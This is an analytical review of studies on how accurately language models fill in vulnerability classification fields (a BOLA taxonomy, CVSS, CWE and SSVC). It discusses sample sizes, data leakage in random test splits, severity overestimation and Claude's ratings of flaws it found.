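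That figure could easily have been different with another 20 reports. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate. It contains every true rate at which a result as far off as 17 out of 20 would not be surprising. With p for the observed share (0.85), n for the number of reports (20) and z for the constant that corresponds to 95% confidence (1.96), the calculation is:

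- Centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) = (0.85 + 0.096) / 1.192 = 0.794
- Half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) = 1.96 × 0.0937 / 1.192 = 0.154
- Interval = 0.794 ± 0.154, or 64.0% to 94.8%

So the model's classifications might differ from the author's on anywhere from one report in twenty to more than one in three. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 69% to 101%, but a share can't exceed 100%. Statisticians therefore prefer Wilson's method for small samples and for shares close to 0 or 1.

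Kaur gives confidence intervals for many of the study's results but not for this one. The paper labels them Wilson intervals, but they match the related Agresti–Coull formula, which gives slightly wider ranges. For Tenant Isolation, for example, the paper reports 3.8% to 16.5%, while Wilson's formula gives 4.1% to 16.2%. The mislabelling doesn't affect the conclusions.

Two people who assigned families at random, in the same proportions as the final data, would agree about 32% of the time. The observed agreement of 85% is far higher, so the model was clearly applying the definitions with some success.

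It is less clear whether other people would apply the definitions the same way. Kaur both wrote the taxonomy and did the blind coding, so the test measures how closely the model followed Kaur's own reading of it. Having a second person code the same 20 reports from the written definitions alone would have shown whether the remaining disagreements came from the model or from the definitions.

### Which family is the largest?

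All three disagreements were over whether a report belonged in Direct Object Reference or Action-Level Object. Kaur identifies this distinction as the taxonomy's main source of ambiguity, because some reports describe both reading and modifying, and someone has to judge which is primary.

These are the two largest families, with 31 and 35 reports. Moving two reports from the larger to the smaller would tie them, and moving three would reverse their order. Kaur settled the three known disagreements through the override procedure, but similar disagreements probably exist among the reports outside the sample.

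Kaur stratified the sample, drawing from several groups of reports separately, but does not describe the groups. If the sample had the same mix of families as the final data, about 16 of the 20 reports came from the two large families, and the model's label differed from Kaur's on 3 of those 16. At that rate, the labels would differ on roughly 12 of all 66 reports in the two families. If the model was wrong on all 12, and eight belonged in Direct Object Reference and four in Action-Level, correcting them would swap the totals, to 35 for Direct Object Reference and 31 for Action-Level. If Kaur instead took similar numbers from every family, the rate of disagreement on the boundary between these two would be much higher.

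Mistakes in opposite directions would partly cancel out, and human review will have caught some of them. Knowing which way the three disagreements went would help a little, but the paper does not include that either.

Even if every report were classified correctly, a lead of 35 to 31 would be weak evidence that one family is more common than the other. If the two were equally common, a split at least that uneven among 66 reports would occur by chance about 71% of the time.

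The order of the categories also depends on how much weight the programmes with the most reports get. HackerOne's own programme supplied 13 of the 84 reports and the US Department of Defense's supplied nine, while 17 of the 29 programmes supplied one each. When Kaur gave every programme the same total weight, Direct Object Reference rose slightly to 37.5% and Action-Level fell to 32.4%.

Kaur draws the right conclusion from this in the results section, describing the two families as "co-dominant", but still calls Action-Level "the single largest confirmed family" in the recommendations to testers. It is safer to say that the two families together make up most of the sample (78.6% of the reports, or 69.9% when each programme counts equally), because errors on the boundary between them cannot affect that total.

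The practical advice also holds whichever family comes first. A common test for BOLA checks whether one account can read another's data. Testers who check only for reading would miss a large share of the problem, because 39 of the 84 reports involved changing, deleting or triggering something, though the exact figure of 39 depends on much the same judgment about the primary action.

### What the other fields recorded

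The study's other findings come from fields that the check on 20 reports did not cover, so they have no published error rate.

Of the 51 reports that revealed the format of the identifier, 31 involved sequential numbers and 20 involved another format, such as usernames, email addresses or encoded identifiers. Developers often hear that they should replace sequential numbers with something harder to guess, but some encoded identifiers only look random. In GraphQL, a language for requesting data from a server, an identifier may contain the name of the service, the type of object and a sequential number, all in an encoding that anyone can reverse. An attacker can decode it, add one to the number and encode it again. Kaur found this in reports about HackerOne and GitLab, among others.

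In 10 of the 84 reports, the attacker reached an object that belonged to someone with higher privileges. In one case, an ordinary Nextcloud user could delete an administrator's external storage. All three attack scenarios in OWASP's 2023 guidance involve users with equal privileges, so Kaur argues that testers should also check whether users can reach objects that belong to someone with higher privileges.

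The companies had rated 30 of the reports High or Critical. Using their ratings removes one source of error, since the model did not have to judge severity, though companies may apply the scale differently.

The model probably makes more errors about the relative rank of two users, which it has to infer from how the report describes them, than about the identifier format. A model that reads "appointment=4418" will seldom fail to recognize a number. However, the identifier format was not visible in 33 of the 84 reports. If companies that use sequential numbers are more willing to leave them visible in a published report, the 31-to-20 split exaggerates how common such numbers are.

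### The claim about human experts

Kaur justifies using a model by citing Marchiori, Donadel and Conti (2025), *Can LLMs Classify CVEs?*, as evidence that models can learn from past vulnerability assessments. According to Kaur, models perform about as well as human experts when their prompts draw on an ontology, a structured description of a field's concepts and how they relate.

The cited paper does not support this. Marchiori and colleagues tested how well models fill in CVSS fields but did not compare them with human experts, and they left the goal of exceeding human performance to future work. Adding CWE descriptions to the prompts, the closest thing to an ontology in their study, did not help and made answers on the impact fields less accurate.

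Kaur's description fits another paper much better, which the study does not cite. Ghosh, von Stockhausen and colleagues (2025) trained a second version of *CVE-LLM* on past assessments by experts at the medical device maker Siemens Healthineers, and added information from security ontologies. Marchiori and colleagues cite that paper, so Kaur may have confused the two papers.

The claim would be too strong even with the citation corrected. In addition to prompting, Ghosh and colleagues trained a small open model on about 350,000 documents and then on examples from the company's own assessments, whereas Kaur gave a general-purpose model instructions. The ontology made almost no difference on their test data, where the model scored 0.94 out of 1 with it and 0.93 without it at deciding whether a flaw affected a product. They report a larger benefit after deployment, on flaws and products that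 the model had not seen before.

Ghosh and colleagues also did not compare the model's accuracy with that of experts. The experts' answers were the reference labels, so they counted as correct by definition. The study compared the model with people on speed, and found that an expert took 194 seconds on average and the model about one second. To show that a model performs comparably to experts, researchers would need at least two experts to assess the same cases independently. They could then see whether the model disagrees with the experts more often than the experts disagree with each other.

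The evidence that structured guidance in a prompt can help is stronger. Mirtaheri, Majd and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Driven Large Language Models for Automating CVSS Score Prediction*, gave models rules and questions for choosing each CVSS value, such as whether an attacker can carry out the attack remotely. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 59% to over 82%. This need not contradict the disappointing result with CWE descriptions, which give background on a type of flaw but no rule for choosing a value. Kaur's written criteria are closer to decision rules.

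For the analysts' role, Kaur cites work by Farr and colleagues on combining models with experts to detect vulnerabilities. None of these studies tested a model on the six BOLA families, so the only direct evidence of how well the model applied them comes from the 20 reports that Kaur coded blind.

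## How accurately do models fill in severity, weakness and priority fields?

Kaur had to produce reference labels by hand and stopped at 20 reports. The standard fields are much easier to test, because analysts have already filled them in for many thousands of flaws. A researcher can give a model only the description of each flaw and count how often its answers match the analysts' labels.

In such tests, the better systems match the reference label on roughly 80% to 90% of CVSS fields, but in one careful test all eight fields were correct for only about half of the flaws. After training, models choose the right weakness category about 70% of the time. SSVC results are much weaker, though they come from a test of cheap models that are now old.

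### Severity, field by field

In *Can LLMs Classify CVEs?*, Marchiori, Donadel and Conti had seven general-purpose models fill in eight severity fields from the descriptions of 1,000 flaws from March 2025 onwards. The models were Gemma 3, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.2, Mistral, Phi 4, Qwen 2.5 and a small version of DeepSeek R1. Six of the seven got Attack Vector right at least 91% of the time, but none got above 48% on Privileges Required or above 47% on Availability. Gemma 3 had the best average over the eight fields, 73.8%.

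Adding three worked examples to the prompt did not meaningfully improve accuracy. Asking Gemma 3 for one field at a time, which takes eight queries instead of one, made it less accurate on several fields.

The researchers also trained a conventional classifier to predict each field from numbers that represent the meaning of each description. It averaged 81.1%. A hybrid that took Attack Vector, Attack Complexity and User Interaction from Gemma 3 and the other five fields from the classifier reached 83.5%.

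This comparison favours the classifier. The researchers trained it on a random 80% of about 45,000 flaws dating back to 2002 and tested it on the other 20%, but they tested the language models on only the newest 1,000. The hybrid's figure is also close to the average of the published field accuracies from the two tests, so it may not come from running the hybrid on a single set of flaws.

Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Description to Score*, ran a larger test with stronger models. They tested six models on more than 31,000 flaws from 2019 to 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3. They also calculated how accurate it would be to ignore the description and always give the most common value. The first two columns below come from Marchiori's team and the last two from Jafarikhah's. The teams tested different flaws, so only columns from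 the same team are at all comparable.

| Field | Gemma 3 | Trained classifier | GPT-5 | Always the commonest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 95% | 89% | 88% | 73% |
| Attack Complexity | 92% | 87% | 85% | 84% |
| Privileges Required | 48% | 73% | 72% | 50% |
| User Interaction | 95% | 87% | 89% | 63% |
| Scope | 82% | 86% | 77% | 68% |
| Confidentiality | 62% | 77% | 76% | 45% |
| Integrity | 70% | 77% | 78% | 37% |
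| Availability | 47% | 77% | 68% | 40% |

The last column gives the baseline, which is the accuracy of always choosing the most common value. GPT-5's 85% on Attack Complexity is less than one percentage point better than answering Low every time, and the other five models did worse than that. Its 78% on Integrity is lower but more than double the baseline. Gemma 3's 48% on Privileges Required is about the same as the baseline, if its test had a similar mix of values.

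GPT-5 averaged 79.0% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second with 76.7% and beat GPT-5 on Attack Vector. The paper lists Grok 3 at 66.4%, the same as DeepSeek R1, but Grok's eight field accuracies average 72.6%, so 66.4% is probably a copying error.

Jafarikhah and colleagues trained a second layer of classifiers to combine the answers of six models, which raised average accuracy from 78.55% for GPT-5 alone to 79.54%. Scope improved by 3.1 points, and no other field improved by much more than one point.

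The gain was small because the models tend to fail on the same flaws. According to the paper, all six were wrong about Availability for 28.7% of flaws, so no method of choosing among their answers could exceed 71.3% accuracy. The exact overlap is uncertain because the paper also says all six were wrong about Attack Complexity for 17.9% of flaws, which is impossible if GPT-5 was wrong on only 15.3%.

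### Training and retrieved examples

Models do better when they can learn from past records. *AutoCVSS* (Sanvito, Arriciati and colleagues, 2025) used more than 27,000 flaws that the NVD scored between January 2023 and April 2024. It tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek R1.

Given only the flaw's description, o3-mini was the most accurate of the four models, at 84.6%. GPT-4o reached 75.7% with a short prompt. Its accuracy rose to 91.5% when a program added the 24 most similar flaws from the training records to the prompt, along with their correct values.

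ModernBERT and CVEDrill, two much smaller models, still beat GPT-4o. Both belong to the BERT family, which classifies text instead of writing it, and each has 150 million parameters or fewer. After fine-tuning (further training on examples of one task), they reached 92.8% and 92.9%. ModernBERT still led GPT-4o narrowly, 92.1% to 90.9%, when the data was cut to about 2,100 flaws.

Language models have a clearer advantage when there are no past records. CVSS 4.0 has different fields from earlier versions, and few flaws had values for it when Sanvito and colleagues tested models on 38 examples that FIRST had published. With the official definitions in its prompt, o3-mini got 78.0% of the fields right, against 56.0% for a program that always chose the most severe values. But the scores computed from o3-mini's answers were off by 2.1 points on average, nearly as much as the program's 2.3. DeepSeek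 R1 got fewer fields right (73.9%), but its scores were off by only 1.2 points. The formula gives some fields more weight than others, so the number of correct fields is a poor guide to the error in the score.

o3-mini did better here than the newer GPT-5 did in the larger test. One likely reason is that the reference labels came from different sources. Sanvito's team used values from the NVD, where one group of analysts applies the same habits to every flaw, while Jafarikhah's team used values from the CVE list, where hundreds of organizations score their own flaws. Human scorers often disagree, and a model cannot match labels that follow no consistent practice.

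### When the answer leaks into the test

The figures above 90% have a more serious weakness, because Sanvito and colleagues split their flaws at random into training and test sets. Vendors often publish batches of flaws with almost identical descriptions, sometimes weeks or months apart. A random split puts some of a batch in each set, so a system can do well by finding a near-copy and repeating its values. Retrieving the 24 most similar records is an especially good way to find near-copies. An analyst's tool could legitimately look up earlier records, but a random split also lets the system use records published after the flaw it is classifying.

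Dixit, Dong and Li (2026), in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, avoided this by training on flaws from 2022 and 2023 and testing on 36,325 from 2024. Their main system was Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned in two and a half hours on a single Apple chip. It got 87.9% of the CVSS fields right.

Their results also give a rough idea of how much a random split can overstate a model's accuracy. During training, they checked the model on 1,000 randomly held-back flaws from 2022 and 2023.

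| Measure | Random flaws from 2022–23 | All flaws from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All eight CVSS fields right | 63.9% | 48.8% |
| Severity rating right | 76.3% | 69.9% |
| Weakness category right | 74.2% | 70.9% |

Leakage is probably not the only reason for the drop. The researchers used the 2022–23 flaws to choose which version of the model to keep, which favours the 2022–23 column, and the mix of flaws or the analysts' habits may have changed in 2024. Still, the right-hand column is the relevant one for anyone using a model on future flaws. Dixit and colleagues make the same point about VLAI, a BERT-type model by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy. Its reported accuracy of over 82% on severity ratings comes from a random split whose training data included flaws from 2024.

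A CVE identifier in the prompt leaks the answer more directly. When Jafarikhah and colleagues added it for 1,000 flaws from 2024, accuracy rose sharply because the models could recall the published vector instead of working it out. Adding the weakness category or the product name made little difference. Jafarikhah's team left identifiers out of their main test and criticized Marchiori's team for including them. That criticism may be mistaken, because Marchiori's paper describes prompts that contain only the vulnerability description.

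Even without an identifier, a model might have memorized a description from its training data. Sanvito and colleagues checked for this by separately examining flaws scored after the models' training data ended, and found similar results. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, a review by Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026), describes a prioritization study in which models could do even better on flaws from after the cutoff. So memorized descriptions are probably a smaller problem than identifiers and near-copies, although two checks on older models cannot rule them out.

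### Predicting severity from early reports

All of these tests use the tidy description in the CVE record. In *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) instead collected 5,581 bug-bounty reports, mailing-list messages and bug-tracker entries that came before the CVE records. These were written on average 38 days before the NVD published a score.

Their system works in steps:

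1. GPT-4o mini decides whether the report describes a security flaw or an ordinary bug.
2. A small classifier removes sentences that it is confident are irrelevant, such as scheduling notes.
3. GPT-4o mini fills in Attack Vector, Attack Complexity, Privileges Required and User Interaction, and cites the sentences that support each value.
4. Four small BERT classifiers fill in Scope, Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability.
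5. The formula turns the eight values into a score.

On 851 held-out reports, the full system's score was off by 0.72 points on average, or 0.96 without the step that removes irrelevant sentences. GPT-4o mini alone was off by 1.31, and a single type of BERT model used for all eight fields was off by 0.81. Ma and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast alone, and all did worse than GPT-4o mini.

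The case for dividing the fields this way is weaker than it appears from the score error. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the small classifiers were more accurate than GPT-4o mini even on the four fields assigned to GPT-4o mini, but they kept the division because it produced better scores. An organization that uses the individual fields as well as the score might do better to let the classifiers fill in all eight.

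GPT-4o mini got Privileges Required right 79% of the time in this study's preliminary tests and 48% of the time in Marchiori's. Much of the difference may come from the input text, since a bug report often shows whether the attacker had to log in, while a short CVE description may leave it out. The prompts and the flaws also differed, so the comparison is only weak evidence that a model's accuracy on this field depends heavily on the input text.

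To limit leaks, the researchers removed CVE identifiers, severity scores and references to official patches, and kept only text from before the NVD's entry. In a manual check of 200 reports, less than 2% of the content still came from hindsight.

### From eight fields to a whole record

One wrong field out of eight can make a record's score wrong, so field-by-field accuracy overstates how well a system works for someone who needs the whole record to be correct.

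Multiplication gives a first estimate. If a model's errors on different fields had nothing to do with each other, the chance of getting all eight right would be the product of the eight accuracies. For Gemma 3, that is:

- First four fields: 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.48 × 0.95 = 0.399
- Last four fields: 0.82 × 0.62 × 0.70 × 0.47 = 0.167
- All eight fields: 0.399 × 0.167 = 0.067

A model that averages 74% accuracy per field would produce a fully correct vector about 7% of the time. The same calculation gives about 15% for GPT-5.

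Errors are not independent, because a vague description can cause mistakes in several fields at once. Errors therefore cluster in fewer records, which leaves more records with none. Gemma 3 probably gets the whole vector right in more than 7% of records, but the share cannot exceed 47%, its accuracy on Availability alone.

Dixit and colleagues counted fully correct vectors directly, so the estimate can be checked against their counts. For their systems, the middle column below shows the average accuracy raised to the eighth power, which is the largest possible product of eight accuracies with that average. The untrained model's row comes from a random sample of 2,000 of the 2024 flaws. The word-count system is a simple classifier that looks only at which words and pairs of words occur in the description.

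| System | Average per field | All eight right, if errors were independent | All eight right, counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, untrained | 60.5% | at most 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Word-count system | 86.9% | at most 32.5% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, fine-tuned | 87.9% | at most 35.6% | 48.8% |

Multiplying the per-field accuracies underestimates whole-vector accuracy each time, but it comes much closer than the per-field average does. It also shows why small differences per field matter. The fine-tuned model beats the word-count system by one point per field and by nearly five points on whole vectors.

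The untrained model averaged 60.5%, while always choosing the most common value in the 2024 data would have averaged about 62%. The model was also bad at arithmetic, and the severity score it wrote matched its own vector only 3.4% of the time. Computing the severity rating from the vector, instead of using the one the model wrote, raised the rating's accuracy from 20.8% to 43.5%.

Most of the fine-tuned model's incorrect vectors had only one or two wrong fields. It got one field wrong in 25.5% of vectors, two in 12.7% and three or more in 13.0%. When only one field was wrong, it was Privileges Required 38% of the time. An analyst who corrected only that field in every record would raise the share of fully correct vectors from 48.8% to about 58.5%.

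Many of these mistakes don't change the severity rating. The model gave the right rating (Low, Medium, High or Critical) for 69.9% of flaws, but in about three out of ten of those cases, it got at least one field wrong. The errors either cancelled out or were too small to move the score into another band.

### Weakness categories

Dixit and colleagues also had their systems choose a CWE category. The fine-tuned model matched the NVD's category for 70.9% of the 2024 flaws, and the word-count system did so for 67.2%. The untrained model matched it for 25.7% of its smaller sample.

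The word-count system could pick only from the 100 most common categories in its training data, or "other", which always counted as wrong, while the fine-tuned model could write any CWE number. Splitting the test flaws into common and rare categories shows how much difference the wider choice made. The figures for common categories are calculated from the published totals.

| Flaws | Number | Word-count system | Fine-tuned model |
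|---|---|---|---|
| In the 100 commonest categories | 33,302 | about 73% | about 77% |
| In rarer categories | 3,023 | 0% | 7.0% |

The fine-tuned model got about 210 of the rare cases right, which added only 0.6 points to its overall accuracy. Most of its lead came from common categories. Both systems were almost perfect on cross-site scripting and SQL injection, which descriptions usually mention by name.

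A schema with only these 100 categories would cover 92% of flaws and leave 8% as "Unclassified". The full catalogue covers every flaw, but a model will usually choose wrongly among categories it has rarely seen. The short list therefore seems safer, provided that the model uses "Unclassified" for flaws outside the list.

Talibzade, Drago and Bergadano (2025), in *On Using LLMs for Vulnerability Classification*, also found that simple word counts work well. They repeated a published benchmark, comparing word-count classifiers with several language models that were given the benchmark's prompts. The word-count classifiers were the most accurate, at 74%. The researchers think this is because CVE descriptions follow set patterns, so a few keywords are enough to classify them. They attribute part of the language models' poor performance to generic prompts, so more specific criteria might close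 the gap.

Small trained models may be enough to fill in the weakness field. Dixit and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Mosievskiy in which RoBERTa, a BERT-type model with 125 million parameters, assigned CWE categories about as well as much larger language models did.

The 70.9% figure gives every mismatch the same weight, which is too harsh in some cases. For example, a project file could cause a heap-based buffer overflow in the program RoboDK. The NVD classified this flaw as CWE-122 (heap-based buffer overflow), while the model chose the broader category above it, CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write). An analyst might want to make the model's answer more specific but would not call it false. Dixit and colleagues do not break their results down by level of the hierarchy, so it is unclear how many errors are this mild.

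In other cases, the description lacks the information needed to reach the NVD's answer. One entry for an NVIDIA graphics driver mentions unauthorized access to files and limited disclosure of information. The model answered CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information. The NVD's category is CWE-125, an out-of-bounds read, which the description never mentions. NVD analysts can open the vendor's advisory, which the model could not access. A test that gave models the linked references would be fairer and would probably produce higher figures.

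### Priority decisions

SSVC has fewer values to fill in than CVSS, but they depend more on context. *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 on 384 flaws, using twelve prompting techniques such as giving worked examples or asking the model to revise its answer. Each model answered every prompt three times for each of three imaginary organizations, for a total of 165,888 queries.

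The models chose a value for each of the four inputs, and a program then followed the decision tree to an outcome. CISA's published values were the reference labels for three of the inputs. CISA does not publish the fourth, the effect on mission and well-being, because it depends on the organisation. The researchers set it to high for a power plant, medium for a supermarket and low for a leisure centre.

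The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is how often a model was correct when it chose a value, and recall is the share of that value's true cases that the model found. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 give an F1 of 0.62. Gemini had the best result on every input.

| Input | Best F1 score |
|---|---|
| Exploitation so far | 0.79 |
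| Automatable | 0.66 |
| Technical impact | 0.65 |
| Mission and well-being | 0.43 |

Each of these is the best result from 48 combinations of model and technique on the same 384 flaws, so each partly reflects luck. Exploitation, one of the inputs, also needs the least judgment, since public records often show whether attackers are using a flaw. The last figure is hard to interpret because a model that disagreed with the researchers about a supermarket was not necessarily wrong.

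Al Haddad and colleagues scored the final outcomes with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If a model matches the reference outcome for 70% of flaws and would match 60% by chance, kappa is (0.70 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 0.25. In the power plant scenario, the four models scored between 0.06 and 0.10. When the researchers gave partial credit for near misses, DeepSeek R1 scored highest and was the only model to reach the range usually described as "fair".

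Chance agreement is high here because most reference outcomes are Track, the least urgent, so Gemini could get such a low kappa even though about 54% of its outcomes were correct across all three scenarios. About 29% of its outcomes were more urgent than the reference. The other three models' outcomes were too urgent more often than they were correct, and all four models chose outcomes that were too urgent more often than ones that were not urgent enough.

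The best F1 scores were only about 0.65 for Automatable and Technical Impact, the two answers a model can contribute under CISA's directive, whose federal deadlines took effect this year. The researchers left out the more expensive models of the time because of cost, so a current model would probably do better. An agency would still need to test one on its own records before relying on it to set a three-day deadline.

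### How solid the evidence is

Ullah and colleagues reviewed 23 studies from 2024 to 2026 on predicting, assessing and prioritizing software flaws with language models. Only seven made their code, data or prompts public, which limits how much of this work others can check. Most did not fully discuss their limitations, and none ran a controlled comparison with analysts' decisions as the outcome. Ullah and colleagues advise readers to treat reported accuracy as an upper bound, mainly because of random splits and leaked answers.

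A single reviewer screened the studies for the review, and some of the evidence came from abstracts. Its 23 studies include *AutoCVSS* but not the tests by Marchiori's and Jafarikhah's teams or the SSVC test, so its counts cover only a sample of the field.

The age of the tested models is a bigger problem for anyone choosing a model now. None of the tests described here used a model released in the second half of 2026, and several used models that were small or cheap even when new. GPT-5's lead of six points over GPT-4o suggests that newer models will do better on the same descriptions.

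How much better models can do depends partly on the descriptions. Dixit and colleagues' fine-tuned model gave the right severity rating for 62% of flaws with descriptions in the shortest quarter (up to 194 characters) and about 74% of those in the longer half. Jafarikhah and colleagues found no strong correlation between length and accuracy. The two findings are compatible because the benefit of extra text levels off after a few sentences, and a correlation coefficient measures how closely the data follow a straight line. A stronger model will make better guesses from a one-line description, but if the description omits a detail such as a login requirement, the model needs the vendor's advisory or the original report to find it.

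## Which mistakes do models repeat, and why?

Accuracy figures show how often a model is wrong but not whether its mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose that 100 flaws all deserve a score of 5.0. An erratic model gives each one either 4.0 or 6.0 at random, and a biased model gives every one 6.0. Both are off by one point every time. But the erratic model's average will usually fall between 4.8 and 5.2, because most of its errors cancel out, while the biased model's average will be 6.0 however many flaws it scores.

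The erratic model makes *random errors*. A *systematic error* recurs in the same direction, like the biased model's errors, or between the same categories, like the confusion between reading and modifying in Kaur's bug reports. Real models make both kinds. In *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, testers at the security company Tenable describe getting different severity rankings from the same prompt. Taking the middle value of several runs would reduce that variation but would not correct a tendency to score too high.

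### Scores that are too high

*Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) looked for such a tendency in bug-bounty reports. These are much longer than CVE descriptions, so they supply more of the details a model needs. They also contain the reporter's own view of how severe the flaw is, and rewards usually rise with severity.

The researchers tested eight models on 240 reports from Huntr, a bug-bounty platform for AI software. The vendor and the reporter had agreed on a full CVSS vector for each report. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek R1, two sizes of Llama 3.1, and small versions of Qwen 2.5, Gemma and Mistral. One prompt only asked for a score, another asked the model to work step by step, a third added a worked example, and a fourth did both. DeepSeek R1 reasons step by step anyway, so it got only two of the prompts, which left 30 combinations of model and prompt.

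The best combinations gave the right severity level for 49.58% of the reports. Always answering Medium would have been right for 39.17%, and a word-count system trained on other reports reached 42.92%. With only 240 reports, each figure could easily be off by about six points.

Every combination scored at least 45.4% of the reports too high, and the worst did so for 91.0%. But one combination scored reports too low about as often as too high, with 47.9% of the reports too low and therefore at most 52.1% too high.

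Models were least accurate on low-severity flaws. With a worked example in the prompt, no model correctly labeled more than one of the 25 Low reports. Seven of the eight models labeled more reports High than were actually High. Raising mainly the low scores puts minor flaws ahead of more serious ones in a repair queue, whereas raising every score by the same amount would preserve the order.

Feng and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because one plausible route to serious damage is enough to justify a high score, and reports seldom rule out every such route.

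### Three causes

To see where the errors came from, the researchers studied the models' reasons for individual values in four reports. They chose three at random and added the only report rated None.

One cause is that models treat possible damage as actual damage. In one case, a reporter found a way to overwrite files on a server and mentioned that an attacker could use it to plant a login key or a backdoor. The agreed value for Confidentiality was None, because the flaw itself discloses no data, but every model that gave a usable answer chose High. DeepSeek R1 reasoned that an attacker who can overwrite files can run code, and can therefore read data. That may well be true, but according to Feng and colleagues, CVSS rates only impact supported by evidence in the report.

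Models also wrongly mark Scope as Changed when the damage is large. Scope changes only when damage extends beyond the vulnerable component's own security authority. In one example from the CVSS specification, a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise all of a computer's system files. Scope is Unchanged because Word and the files it can reach are under the same authority, but all eight models marked it Changed. The same mistake on the clinic's booking website would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6.

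The remaining cause is missing information. Someone who reports a flaw in a software library may not know whether the programs that use the library pass it data from the internet. Models often described a report as incomplete and then gave it a higher severity. GPT-4o's stated reason was caution.

Assuming the worst when details are missing is a mistake under some scoring rules but not others. According to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, NVD analysts do this, and they score a flaw with no published details 10.0. Models may have learned to do the same from NVD records. An organization that wants a different rule needs to write it into the criteria.

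Four reports can show that these mistakes happen, but not how often. Feng and colleagues did not count the causes across all 240 reports, so they have not measured how much of the overestimation each cause explains. The evidence on Scope is especially limited, consisting mainly of the Word example and one real report. Jafarikhah and colleagues found the opposite on short CVE descriptions, where most models favoured Unchanged.

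Some errors were purely arithmetic. For a vector with a correct score of 10.0, DeepSeek R1 and the larger Llama model both gave 9.8. DeepSeek R1 used a figure it attributed to an official calculator, while Llama assigned a numerical weight to Scope, which has none. Computing the score from the model's own vector removes these errors. In this case it would have raised the score, so correcting the arithmetic does not fix overestimation.

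### Do current models still overestimate?

Most of the eight models are old, and the newest, DeepSeek R1, came out in January 2025. Four have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Feng and colleagues tried two current models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, on just four reports.

Opus had a copy of the CVSS specification and a calculation tool, and it computed every score correctly. A current model also got the Word example right, though it may have remembered the answer from the specification. But Opus still treated possible damage as actual. One report described a website that let users change their email address without entering a password. The reporter had not claimed that this allowed account takeover, but Opus reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, so it rated both Confidentiality and Integrity High.

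More data on current models comes from Anthropic, which uses Claude models to find flaws in open-source software. The task is different because Claude rates flaws it found itself in the code. In November, Anthropic (2026) compared Claude's initial ratings with those of the outside security firms that reviewed the flaws.

| Claude's rating | Firm: Critical | Firm: High | Firm: Medium | Firm: Low |
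|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude and the firms gave the same rating to 88% of the 1,868 flaws. Claude's rating was higher in 169 of the remaining cases and lower in 56. Of the 55 flaws that the firms rated Low, Claude also rated 27 Low, a better result than one in 25.

The table probably omits most of the disagreements, though. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave results for flaws that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had rated High or Critical. Reviewers, nearly all of them from outside firms, had confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as High or Critical. That implies 493 downgrades, while the November table contains only 57 despite covering a longer period. The gap is probably because the table includes only flaws that Anthropic has reported to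 the software's maintainers or plans to report, and Anthropic gives priority to the severe ones.

The May figures have the opposite weakness. Reviewers checked only flaws with high ratings, so they could discover overestimates but not underestimates.

Maintainers disagreed with Claude's severity ratings more than the firms did. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports that, among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% High or Critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) reports that the security company Echo examined 27 flaws with CVE identifiers and found that Mythos Preview had rated 13 too high and one too low.

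One of the 27 was a flaw in Temporal Server, a program for managing long-running tasks. Mythos Preview rated it Critical. The maintainers scored it 2.3 (Low) because the attacker must already hold a privileged internal credential. Anthropic attributes such gaps to project-specific rules that maintainers apply but Claude cannot see. Current models seem to overestimate less than older ones did, but missing context still leads them to rate some flaws far too high.

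### What might help

Sharper definitions seem most promising for Scope, because the specification already settles cases like the Word flaw. We can't tell from Feng and colleagues' main test whether they would work, because its prompts did not state the CVSS rules. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' test, rules helped GPT-4o considerably. But Opus inferred the account takeover even though it had the whole specification, so providing the rules is not always enough.

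An explicit "unknown" value helps to show which fields can't be determined from a report. When the prompt allowed it, Haiku and Opus both marked Attack Vector and Privileges Required as undetermined for all three reports about software libraries. Someone still has to decide how to handle these fields. Opus's best guess for Attack Vector was network for one library flaw and local for another, although neither report gave enough information to determine it.

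Restructuring the reports had mixed results. Feng and colleagues had a model convert each of the four reports into a form with separate fields for what the attacker gains, what the demonstration showed, what the reporter says could follow, and which facts are missing. The reporter's claims about what could follow did not count towards the score.

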